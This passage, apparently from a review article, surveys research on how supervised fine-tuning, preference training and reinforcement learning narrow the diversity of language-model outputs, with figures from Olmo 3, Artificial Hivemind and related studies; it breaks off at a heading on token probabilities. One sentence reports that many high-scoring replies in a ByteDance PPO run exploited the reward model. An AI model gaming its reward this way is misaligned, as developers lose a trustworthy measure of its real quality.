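Karouzos and colleagues could start from the base model because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after every stage. They compared 13 of these copies, or checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions about values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 replies and measured how much they differed in wording, meaning and logic.

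The checkpoints belong to three lines:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and the same two later stages follow.
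- RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity, so the figures cover only final answers.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
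| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity happened during SFT on all 15 tasks. Diversity fell most on questions about values. By the end of training, it had dropped by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss during SFT to the small number of teachers, since imitating two similar models produces a narrow distribution even without a reward.

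They also checked whether writing out the reasoning made the answers alike. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the Think models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 32 points on geometry, but on nearly all tasks the answers were no more varied. The narrowing was therefore in the trained model and did not depend on the reasoning format. Stories were a partial exception, becoming slightly more varied without the reasoning.

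#### When reinforcement learning did remove variety

On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity, a large loss that the averages don't show. Only SFT removed more. DPO had slightly increased diversity on that task, so there was more to lose. According to the researchers, rewarding correct answers concentrated probability on the most common correct method. In the Think line, which had little variety left, the same kind of training slightly increased diversity on most tasks.

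The loss of diversity also depended on the type of reward. RL-Zero models rewarded for obeying format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%. The mathematics models fell in between.

Even the small gain in the Think line depends on how diversity is measured. During reinforcement learning, n-gram diversity, which measures variety in wording, fell on nearly all tasks, while embedding diversity, which measures variety in meaning, rose slightly on most of them.

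#### Limits of the comparison

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, whereas Kirk and colleagues used classic RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty let the Think models recover replies that earlier stages had suppressed. They had no otherwise identical run with the penalty for comparison, so this remains a guess.

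The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the further training reduced this loss to 38%. Supervised fine-tuning on a broad mixture can therefore restore some variety, but this result does not show how much the same mixture would have removed from the base model. The shared starting point might also help explain why both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity.

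RL-Zero's 93% is limited evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models had not improved much. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% per attempt for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. An automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training that barely changes a model will also preserve its variety. Part of the variety lost in the other two lines was wrong answers, which RL-Zero removed less thoroughly.

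#### More teachers

The Olmo 3 comparison suggests that the breadth of the SFT data matters, but the model lines differ in too many other ways to prove it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning models on synthetic text from different numbers of sources. Using several sources reduced the collapse and preserved more variety in the output. This supports the explanation that variety falls when the SFT data comes from too few teachers, and developers can change the number of teachers before any reward training begins.

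Narrow SFT data, rather than unsuitable measures, might also explain why Kirk and colleagues saw no loss of diversity from RLHF in their instruction-following tests. The AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained on the outputs of a single model, text-davinci-003, which had itself been through RLHF, so PPO may have had little variety left to remove.

### Entropy during reinforcement learning

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a stage shows how much the model changed, but not whether it changed steadily. Two studies tracked the change during training with learned rewards.

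Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO against a learned reward model. After each pass through the data, Tomihari measured the entropy of the first token of a reply. The first token depends only on the prompt, so its entropy can be compared fairly between checkpoints. Entropy fell with every pass. Whole replies also became less diverse in both meaning and style.

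The gain in reward came partly from this concentration. When Tomihari drew many replies from each model and kept the best, the SFT model's reward came closer to the GRPO model's as the number of replies grew. The SFT model could already write many of the high-scoring replies but produced them less often.

Tomihari also proposes a mechanism. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer uses them to score every possible next token. If two contexts have similar features, raising a token's score in one also raises it in the other. In Pythia, the features of different samples had a high average cosine similarity of 0.61, so rewarding a token in one reply tends to make it more likely elsewhere. SFT updates spread in the same way, but in reinforcement learning the model samples the tokens itself, so rewarded updates strengthen its existing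 tendencies. The argument covers only the part of the update that passes through the final layer, and changes to the features can counteract the effect.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO at a much larger scale, training ByteDance models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The entropy of replies fell throughout training. Adding five million prompts to the original one million did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

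Selecting and reordering the training prompts changed where entropy fell. The team scored the model's replies to the new prompts and kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores, because they had found that many high-scoring replies exploited the reward. They also trained on mathematics and code first. Entropy was then higher than with ordinary PPO on creative writing and role-play, but lower on mathematics and code. The researchers think that creative prompts whose sampled replies differ widely teach the model crude distinctions and reduce variety early in training. Because they made both changes together, the entropy results cannot separate the effect of prompt selection from that of task order.

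These results rule out the claim that all the variety is gone before reinforcement learning begins. Tomihari's model had already been through SFT, and it kept losing variety during reinforcement learning by every measure in the study. The ByteDance evidence is less direct, because falling entropy does not by itself show that whole replies became alike.

### Real conflicts and differences in measurement

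The studies look less contradictory when each loss of variety is expressed as a share of what remained at the start of the stage. These shares are calculated from the published embedding distances and percentages.

| Study | Starting point | Training | Share of remaining diversity lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirk and colleagues, five OPT sizes | SFT on Reddit summaries | PPO, learned reward | 69% to 87% |
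| Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct | After SFT | DPO | 37% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct | After DPO | Verifiable rewards | 13% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Think | After SFT | DPO | 11% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Think | After DPO | Verifiable rewards | None (12% gain) |
| Karouzos and colleagues, RL-Zero | Base model | Verifiable rewards | 7% |

The two studies used different sampling settings, so small gaps between their results mean nothing, but the gap between 87% and 13% is too large to dismiss. Both results can be right because the studies tested different kinds of training. The OPT models had learned from summaries written by thousands of Reddit users, so there was plenty of variety for PPO to remove. They were then trained on one narrow task with a learned reward that ranked every summary above or below the others. Olmo 3 had learned mostly from other models' answers,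 and a verifiable reward usually gives all correct answers the same score.

How much of the lost variety can be attributed to reinforcement learning depends partly on how DPO is classified. DPO needs no sampling during training, but it learns from the same kind of preferences as RLHF and has the same theoretical optimum. In the Instruct line, it removed more than a third of the remaining variety. Nearly all the loss came before reinforcement learning if DPO is grouped with SFT, but a substantial part of the Instruct loss is due to preference training if DPO is counted as such.

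The two accounts of text-davinci-003 could both be right because they mostly describe different things, one the probabilities of the next number in a few prompts and the other whole poems. The same applies to the falling entropy at ByteDance and the slight gain in embedding diversity in the Think line, where n-gram diversity fell at the same time.

Results partly conflict on whether reinforcement learning can restore lost variety. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) tracks pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. During SFT, single-attempt success rose, but pass@k for larger k fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. This agrees with the Olmo 3 result that SFT can cause most of the loss of variety. The lack of recovery fits less well with the Think line, although a gain of four percentage points in embedding diversity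 is small and need not produce more correct answers.

Karouzos and colleagues note that their 62% loss of diversity from SFT contradicts earlier findings that SFT barely affects diversity. They argue that the effect depends on how broad the SFT data is. This explanation fits both the partial recovery in the Instruct line and the results of Schaffelder and Gatt. None of these experiments fine-tuned the same base model on narrow and broad data and then ran PPO on both versions against the same learned reward. If the loss during PPO depends on how much variety the model has beforehand, PPO should remove more from the broadly trained version, and the two versions should end up with similar variety.

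All of these comparisons could also miss some kinds of lost variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge diversity by wording and embeddings, so a stage that appears harmless on those measures may still have left a model with only a few kinds of story.

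## The case that narrowing is largely the removal of bad answers

A base model's variety includes wrong answers, digressions and replies that become incoherent. The usual diversity scores do not measure quality, so they fall when training removes these failures. On this view, much of the narrowing is an improvement, and the drop in the scores is larger than the loss to users.

Suppose a base model answers "What is 15% of 80?" sixteen times. Seven answers are right, four by multiplying 80 by 0.15 and three by adding 10% of 80 to 5% of 80. The other nine are all different wrong numbers. The distance between two answers is 0 if both the result and the method match, and 1 otherwise. The table gives the mean pairwise distance for this model and for two trained models that always answer correctly. One trained model multiplies by 0.15 nine times and adds the two percentages seven times, and the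 other always multiplies by 0.15.

| | Base model | Trained, both methods | Trained, one method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Correct answers only | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0 |

When the model keeps both methods of solving the problem, diversity falls by 0.40 overall but by only 0.05 among correct answers, so nearly all the loss comes from removing wrong answers. When it keeps only one, the fall among correct answers is about 62% of the overall fall, because the model has also lost a good method.

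### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison for the Olmo 3 models on six automatically checked tests. They measured embedding diversity across all sixteen answers to a problem, then across only the correct ones when there were at least two. The first column below gives the share of the lost diversity that the paper's text reports as persisting among correct answers. The second gives that share as calculated from the average scores in the appendix for the finished Think and Instruct models.

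| Test | Share in the text | Share implied by the averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (checkable format rules) | 83% | 91% to 95% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57% to 64% | 60% to 71% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% | 62% to 65% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct only) |

The MBPP figures are inconsistent on whether errors account for most of the loss. Based on the averages, errors account for about 38% of the Instruct model's loss, so the two shares may be swapped in the text. Different ways of averaging over problems could also explain some of the gaps. For IFEval and HumanEval, both calculations support the same conclusion.

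On IFEval, the base model's diversity was 0.35 over all replies and 0.33 over those that followed the format rules. A reply can follow a format rule and still say almost anything, which helps explain why the two figures are so close. In the finished Think model, diversity among replies that followed the rules was only 0.19, so removing replies that broke them cannot account for the fall. On HumanEval, the base model's diversity was 0.41 over all programs but only 0.12 over correct ones, so most of its variety came from programs that did not work.

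The HumanEval figure probably understates the loss of good variety. The paper's tables list the base model's accuracy on HumanEval as both 1.6% and 18%, and either way there are few correct programs to compare. The problems the base model solved at least twice were probably the easiest, and correct programs for easy problems tend to be alike.

Losing variety among correct answers makes majority voting, where a user samples several answers and takes the most common one, less effective. Two Olmo 3 models, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning switched off, each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much diversity among its correct answers, and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models differ in other ways too, so diversity may not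 explain the whole gap.

### Diversity among outputs of acceptable quality

Many tasks have no answer key, but researchers can still exclude or discount poor outputs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, did this for programs and stories. For programs, they wrote 108 prompts that describe an input, such as a list of number tuples, and ask for a function to process it without specifying what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt, and its score was

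effective diversity = number of different working programs / number of programs sampled

A program counts as working if it runs without error and returns a value for every test input. Two programs count as different if their outputs differ on at least one of those inputs, so renaming variables does not make a program different.

Models trained on preferences scored higher than SFT models and base models, but when the team looked only at working programs, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. Both results can hold because the score is the number of distinct working programs divided by the number of all programs generated. Suppose two models each generate 32 programs. If 12 of the first model's programs work and 10 of those are distinct, it scores 0.31. If 28 of the second model's programs work and 16 of those are distinct, it scores 0.50, although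 a larger share of its working programs are repeats. Someone who discards the broken programs still gets more distinct ones from the second model.

A function that returns its input unchanged would count as working, so the score measures how many different things a model's programs do, but not whether anyone would want them.

#### How the story score weighs quality

For stories, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged both quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1. The distance between stories a and b was

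distance = quality(a) × quality(b) × (1 − similarity)

These results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and its openly released Tulu 3 versions. They are percentages, averaged over three prompt styles.

| Model | Quality | Diversity before adjustment | Diversity adjusted for quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| PPO | 89 | 28 | 19 |

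SFT doubled the adjusted score. Preference and reward training then halved the unadjusted diversity, but quality rose enough to offset the loss almost exactly. In the paper's statistical summary, reinforcement learning is well ahead of SFT on the adjusted score, but this lead does not appear in the raw scores at this size or at 70 billion parameters.

The formula also weights quality heavily, because it multiplies by the quality of both stories. If average quality rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.36 to 0.81, so diversity can fall by more than half without lowering the score. Multiplying the average diversity in the table by quality only once would put SFT first, at about 34%, compared with 25% for PPO and 24% for the base model. Requiring both stories to be good is reasonable, but whether SFT or PPO ranks higher depends on that choice. The base model comes last either way,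 which supports the view that much of its variety has little value.

### Several views in one reply

Diversity scores can also fall because each reply covers more. A base model might argue yes in one reply and no in the next, while a trained model explains both sides every time. The trained model's replies are more alike, but a user who reads only one of them sees more of the debate.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of replies, or a single reply, Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable. Distributional pluralism, by contrast, is variety across repeated replies.

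Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that training moves models from expressing different views in different replies to covering several views in one reply. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as requests for advice. On the contested questions, the average reply grew from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's average helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. The average word overlap between replies to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

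To see what the chat model's replies left out, the researchers drew five base-model replies to each open-ended question and had GPT-4 rate how much of each the chat model's reply covered. Base replies with a lot of uncovered material tended to get low ratings for helpfulness. On the contested questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and did so consistently.

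Lake and colleagues also tried to reproduce the chat model's replies without further training. They gave the base model example conversations and a summary of the chat model's answer, then took the closest of five attempts. On the open-ended questions, the word overlap between that attempt and the chat reply was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two chat replies. This suggests that training selects from replies the base model could already write. It is weaker evidence that the base model would include the same content without the summary.

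The argument's main weakness is its reliance on GPT-4's ratings. If GPT-4 is biased toward thorough, assistant-like answers, it may rate a blunt statement of an unusual opinion as unhelpful, and losing that opinion would then count as no great loss. The study also used small models and only two sets of English questions. Lake and colleagues caution that their comparison would not detect views absent from the base model itself.

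#### Whether "both sides" means every side

A reply that gives one argument for and one against counts as presenting both sides, even if people hold five distinct positions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the views in a reply with a list of views that people support:

coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

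If a list contains five views that people support, and a reply presents four views, three of which are on the list, the reply's coverage is 60% (three of five) and its validity is 75% (three of four). Paraphrases of one view must count only once, and both scores depend on who compiled the list.

This check is needed even when a model's tone is balanced. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which coverage of viewpoints had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A model can therefore sound neutral while leaving out views that many people hold.

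### When there is no single right answer

Removing bad answers explains a loss of variety only where some answers are bad. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should define useful variety separately for each kind of task. AI judges that applied such definitions correlated with human annotations at 0.93, compared with 0.81 for embedding measures and 0.67 for vocabulary measures.

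Random numbers make a clean test because every number in the range is equally acceptable. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each, discarding the few that broke the instructions. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, though they slightly preferred 7. The trained models strongly favoured 7 and were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread. Because all the answers counted were valid, the removal of bad answers cannot explain the change.

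When the models wrote ten numbers in a single reply, the trained ones spread their choices much more evenly, and some of the 70-billion-parameter versions did so more evenly than the base model. Lake and colleagues describe a similar shift, in which variety moves inside the reply. The trained models still avoided repeating a number, whereas a random sequence of ten usually contains repeats.

Doing some tasks well requires being unpredictable. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move and played the best counter to the likeliest one. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won, while Meta's instruction-tuned version lost 50 points more. Rock is never a wrong move by itself, but a player who nearly always chooses it will lose to this opponent.

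#### Stories

The Olmo 3 models show both sides of the argument most clearly in creative writing. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the finished Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the effective number of distinct stories among sixteen, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. If the judge is right, a reader who wants one story is better off with a trained model, though sixteen stories from it will contain far fewer distinct ideas than sixteen from the base model.

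The win rate does not show that the stories lost in training were based on bad ideas. The judge compared finished stories, so a base model could lose because it wrote an original plot badly. Training could in principle improve the prose and keep the plots. Karouzos and colleagues also treat the judge's ratings of creative work as supplementary evidence because such ratings have known limitations. Researchers could separate better quality from reduced variety by drawing many base-model stories, keeping those that human readers rate as highly as the trained model's, and comparing their variety with that of an equal number of the trained model's stories.

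West and Potts report that human readers in a small poetry contest found base models' poems the most original in every comparison, while training seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. If a reward favours pleasant writing, training will remove less pleasant poems even when readers find them more original.

The argument about longer replies does not help much here either, because a story cannot replace the different stories a model might have written in the way that one essay can set out several opinions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' writing with individual human responses. This comparison can reveal events and relationships that models fail to produce.

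#### Contested values

On the PRISM conversations, the effective number of distinct replies from the Olmo 3 models, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Some of this narrowing could be harmless, with each reply presenting several views, because the score compares whole replies and does not count the opinions inside them.

In the version of the contradiction-based measure that Karouzos and colleagues use, a score above 1 means that replies contradict one another more than they agree. The base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's replies therefore still conflicted, even though their embeddings had moved much closer together. The researchers could not tell whether the conflicts reflected a real range of opinions or an inconsistent model, and their measures do not identify which perspectives had disappeared.

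## Whether replies become generic and overconfident

Dialogue models gave generic replies long before developers trained them on human preferences. In the mid-2010s, models trained purely by imitation answered almost any message with "I don't know", and researchers tried reinforcement learning to fix this. Current assistants rarely give that reply, but people now complain that they all give much the same polished answer and sound too sure of it.

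### Why early models said "I don't know"

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles and listed the replies it ranked highest for some simple questions. The paper gives average log-probabilities, converted here into a typical probability per token.

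| Question | Generic reply | Probability per token | Specific reply | Probability per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is your name? | I don't know. | 0.40 | My name is Robert. | 0.21 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | 0.45 | Twenty-five. | 0.19 |
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | 0.42 | I'm going home. | 0.34 |

Only 0.45% of the subtitle lines contained "I don't know". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that such a phrase can still be the most likely reply because dull replies are much more alike than interesting ones. Suppose 5% of people dodge a question about their name with "I don't know", and the other 95% give one of a thousand equally common names. Each name then has a probability of just under 0.1%, so "I don't know" is about fifty times as likely as any of them.

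Even if a model had learned these proportions perfectly, a program that always looked for the single most likely reply would output "I don't know". The search procedure in these early systems did roughly that. Sampling from the same model would produce a name 19 times out of 20. The generic replies therefore came partly from how programs picked them and partly from whatever the models had failed to learn.

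The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed left the training alone and changed the ranking of replies:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ × log p(reply)

The second term penalises replies that are common whatever the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 5% after the question about names and 0.4% after messages in general. At λ = 1, it scores log(12.5), or 2.5. If "My name is Robert" has a probability of 0.095% after the question and 0.0001% in general, it scores log(950), or 6.9, and ranks well above "I don't know". On the subtitle data, this ranking raised distinct-1 from 0.006 to 0.018 and distinct-2 from 0.014 to 0.066. The penalty also lowered the scores of ordinary fluent sentences, so the team applied it only to the first few words of a reply.

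### Reinforcement learning as a cure for dull replies

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a dialogue model with a reward that penalized dull replies. Half of the reward measured coherence, meaning how well the message and the reply predicted each other. A quarter rewarded turns that differed in meaning from the same speaker's previous turn. The last quarter rewarded replies that made eight stock phrases, such as "I have no idea", less likely to follow. Two copies of the model exchanged messages for up to five turns, and a policy-gradient algorithm, a simpler forerunner of PPO, made the high-reward replies more likely.

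| | Imitation only | Mutual-information model | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct-1 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Turns before a dull or repeated line | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The mutual-information model in the middle column uses a version of the earlier remedy that also scores how well the reply predicts the message. Human judges preferred the reinforcement learning model's five-turn conversations to that model's by 72% to 12%. The margin for single replies was only 40% to 36%. The third row is weaker evidence than the judges' preferences, because a conversation ended when a model produced one of eight listed dull phrases, and the reward had trained the reinforcement learning model to avoid provoking such phrases.

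The model also became more likely to end its turns with a question, which makes them easy to answer. Some conversations fell into loops in which the speakers kept asking each other's name and age, because the reward penalised repetition only between a speaker's consecutive turns.

Sankar and Ravi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes*, used a model that first chose what kind of thing to say, such as a question, a suggestion or an apology, and then worded it. They applied reinforcement learning only to the first step, because they worried that training every word this way would make the language unnatural. The reward again penalised replies that were likely to draw a dull response. Distinct-1 rose from 0.005 to 0.011 and distinct-2 from 0.018 to 0.033.

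Eight stock phrases together made up about 56% of sampled replies before reinforcement learning and 15% after it. "I don't understand why" fell from 15.6% to zero, and "I don't know how" from 14.0% to zero. Two phrases became slightly more common, "thank you so much" (7.3% to 7.6%) and "I have no idea" (3.3% to 4.3%). "I have no idea" means the same as "I don't know", so some evasive replies remained in different wording. Still, judges found the new replies more diverse by 55% to 29% and more relevant by 43% to 27%.

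Reinforcement learning doesn't make replies generic by itself. In these experiments it made them less generic, because the reward penalized stock phrases. The models were small, and the diversity scores compared replies to different messages, so the scores don't show how much replies to the same message varied.

#### A reward that ignores dullness

Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a small language model for chit-chat on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The reward combined METEOR, which measures overlap with the reply a person had written, with a check on whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question or giving information. It had no term for how interesting a reply was. People then rated 100 replies from each system.

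PPO without supervised fine-tuning scored higher than SFT for coherence (4.18 against 3.96) but lower for quality (3.32 against 3.59). The paper's summary lists dialogue among the tasks where reinforcement learning beats supervised training in human ratings, but for PPO this is true only of coherence. A bland reply can still be coherent, which would explain the pattern, although the ratings do not test this. When the researchers ran PPO after SFT, as developers of assistants usually do, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for SFT alone. With 100 replies per system, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

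### How alike current assistants are

The best-known evidence that modern assistants give generic replies comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, took 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

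A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same question normally are. Jiang and colleagues give only a reference point for unrelated requests, whose replies have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed replies from 43 of the original models using a stricter comparison, pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. For example, one reply might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it.

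The same team examined the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. The replies had appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". A language model labelled each reply by what it compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the original replies and weaving in 3%. In 750 new replies from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, rivers appeared in 81%. These figures contradict the two-cluster description, but they hardly suggest that the models are more varied, since one metaphor dominates both sets.

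#### Comparison with people

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does the same may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies for comparison, but abandoned a small pilot because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids that problem by using norms that psychologists published in 2004, and avoids embeddings by asking for one-word answers. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked for any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 of the categories, the norms record what American undergraduates wrote first when they listed examples.

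| | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Share answering "oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Share answering "orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Effective number of answers, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The last row counts each model once, so an answer that one model repeats eight times is not counted eight times. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. The students were a narrow population, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap between people and models.

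*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how many distinct answers a model can give, also found that leading models produced much less variety than human writers and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) simulated groups of people with language models and compared their associations between words and colours, and their judgments of how similar two concepts are, with those of real groups. No model matched the variation among real people, and models trained on preferences generally showed less variation than versions with only instruction tuning.

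#### Whether assistants are converging

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Within each period, they measured the embedding distance between replies from different companies' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on a classic creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests that Jiang and colleagues had collected. Both trends held in all 1,000 resamplings of the models.

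The results for one-word answers are more mixed. Parikh finds that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers over successive releases, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models moved away from them. There is no significant trend across the six main families when the analysis compares only models of similar size.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, suggest that whether replies are becoming more generic depends on which features researchers measure. They compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 features, including vocabulary, layout and opening phrases. Replies from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while replies from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Embedding similarity between models did increase, as Patel and colleagues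 found, but embeddings miss much of what readers notice. In a test on 90 pairs of replies, embedding similarity correlated with people's ratings of similarity in meaning (0.42) but not significantly with their ratings of similarity in form.

An assistant's opening phrases can be generic without resembling those of its competitors. In the same study, the distance between openings averaged 0.07 for replies from one model to the same prompt, 0.32 for replies from different models, and 0.36 for random pairs of replies. Each model therefore has its own habitual way to begin, and openings from two models differ almost as much as those of unrelated replies. A person who uses only one assistant would see the same opening repeatedly.

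#### What reward training contributes

Most of the figures above come from finished products, so they cannot separate the effect of reward training from everything else the companies did. The comparison by Murthy and colleagues is an exception, and two of the surveys also followed models through their training stages. In two training pipelines, Qiu and colleagues found that each model's own conventions emerged during SFT. Later stages generally made replies more similar in meaning, but they strengthened some differences in structure, wording and formatting and reduced others. Parikh also tested openly released models after each stage. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model:

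| Stage | Answers that match the 105 models' favourite | "Serendipity" when asked for any word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 23% | 0% |
| After SFT | 54% | 14% |
| After DPO | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% |

Most of the shift towards the common answer happened during SFT, which agrees with the diversity losses Karouzos and colleagues measured in other Olmo 3 models. "Serendipity" appeared with SFT, then became rarer during preference and reward training. In a smaller model, Tülu 3, the share of answers matching the favourite fell from 22% after SFT to 18% at the end of training.

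Part of the jump during SFT comes from the model learning to answer. To separate out this effect, Parikh checked which of the common answers each base model already assigned the highest probability. The 32-billion-parameter base model ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories, and SFT did not raise that figure. The preference therefore existed before SFT, which made the model give the favourite more often. Word frequency doesn't explain the favourites, since the most common answer was also the most frequent word among those the models gave in only 14 of the 96 categories.

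Reasoning before answering also seems to make models' answers more conventional. Of 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more common answers with it on. Karouzos and colleagues found that removing the reasoning from Olmo 3 models left their answers about as similar to one another as before, but they measured variety within one model rather than agreement with other models.

Reward models may still make replies more generic where tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each example and found that reward models tracked those ratings less well when the raters disagreed, even among replies of similar overall quality. Optimising such a score does little to preserve replies that only some readers love.

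### Calibration error

An assistant that sounds sure of itself is overconfident only if its answers are wrong more often than its confidence implies. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

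Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. This model is right 69% of the time overall, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer 69% confidence.

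#### Token probabilities

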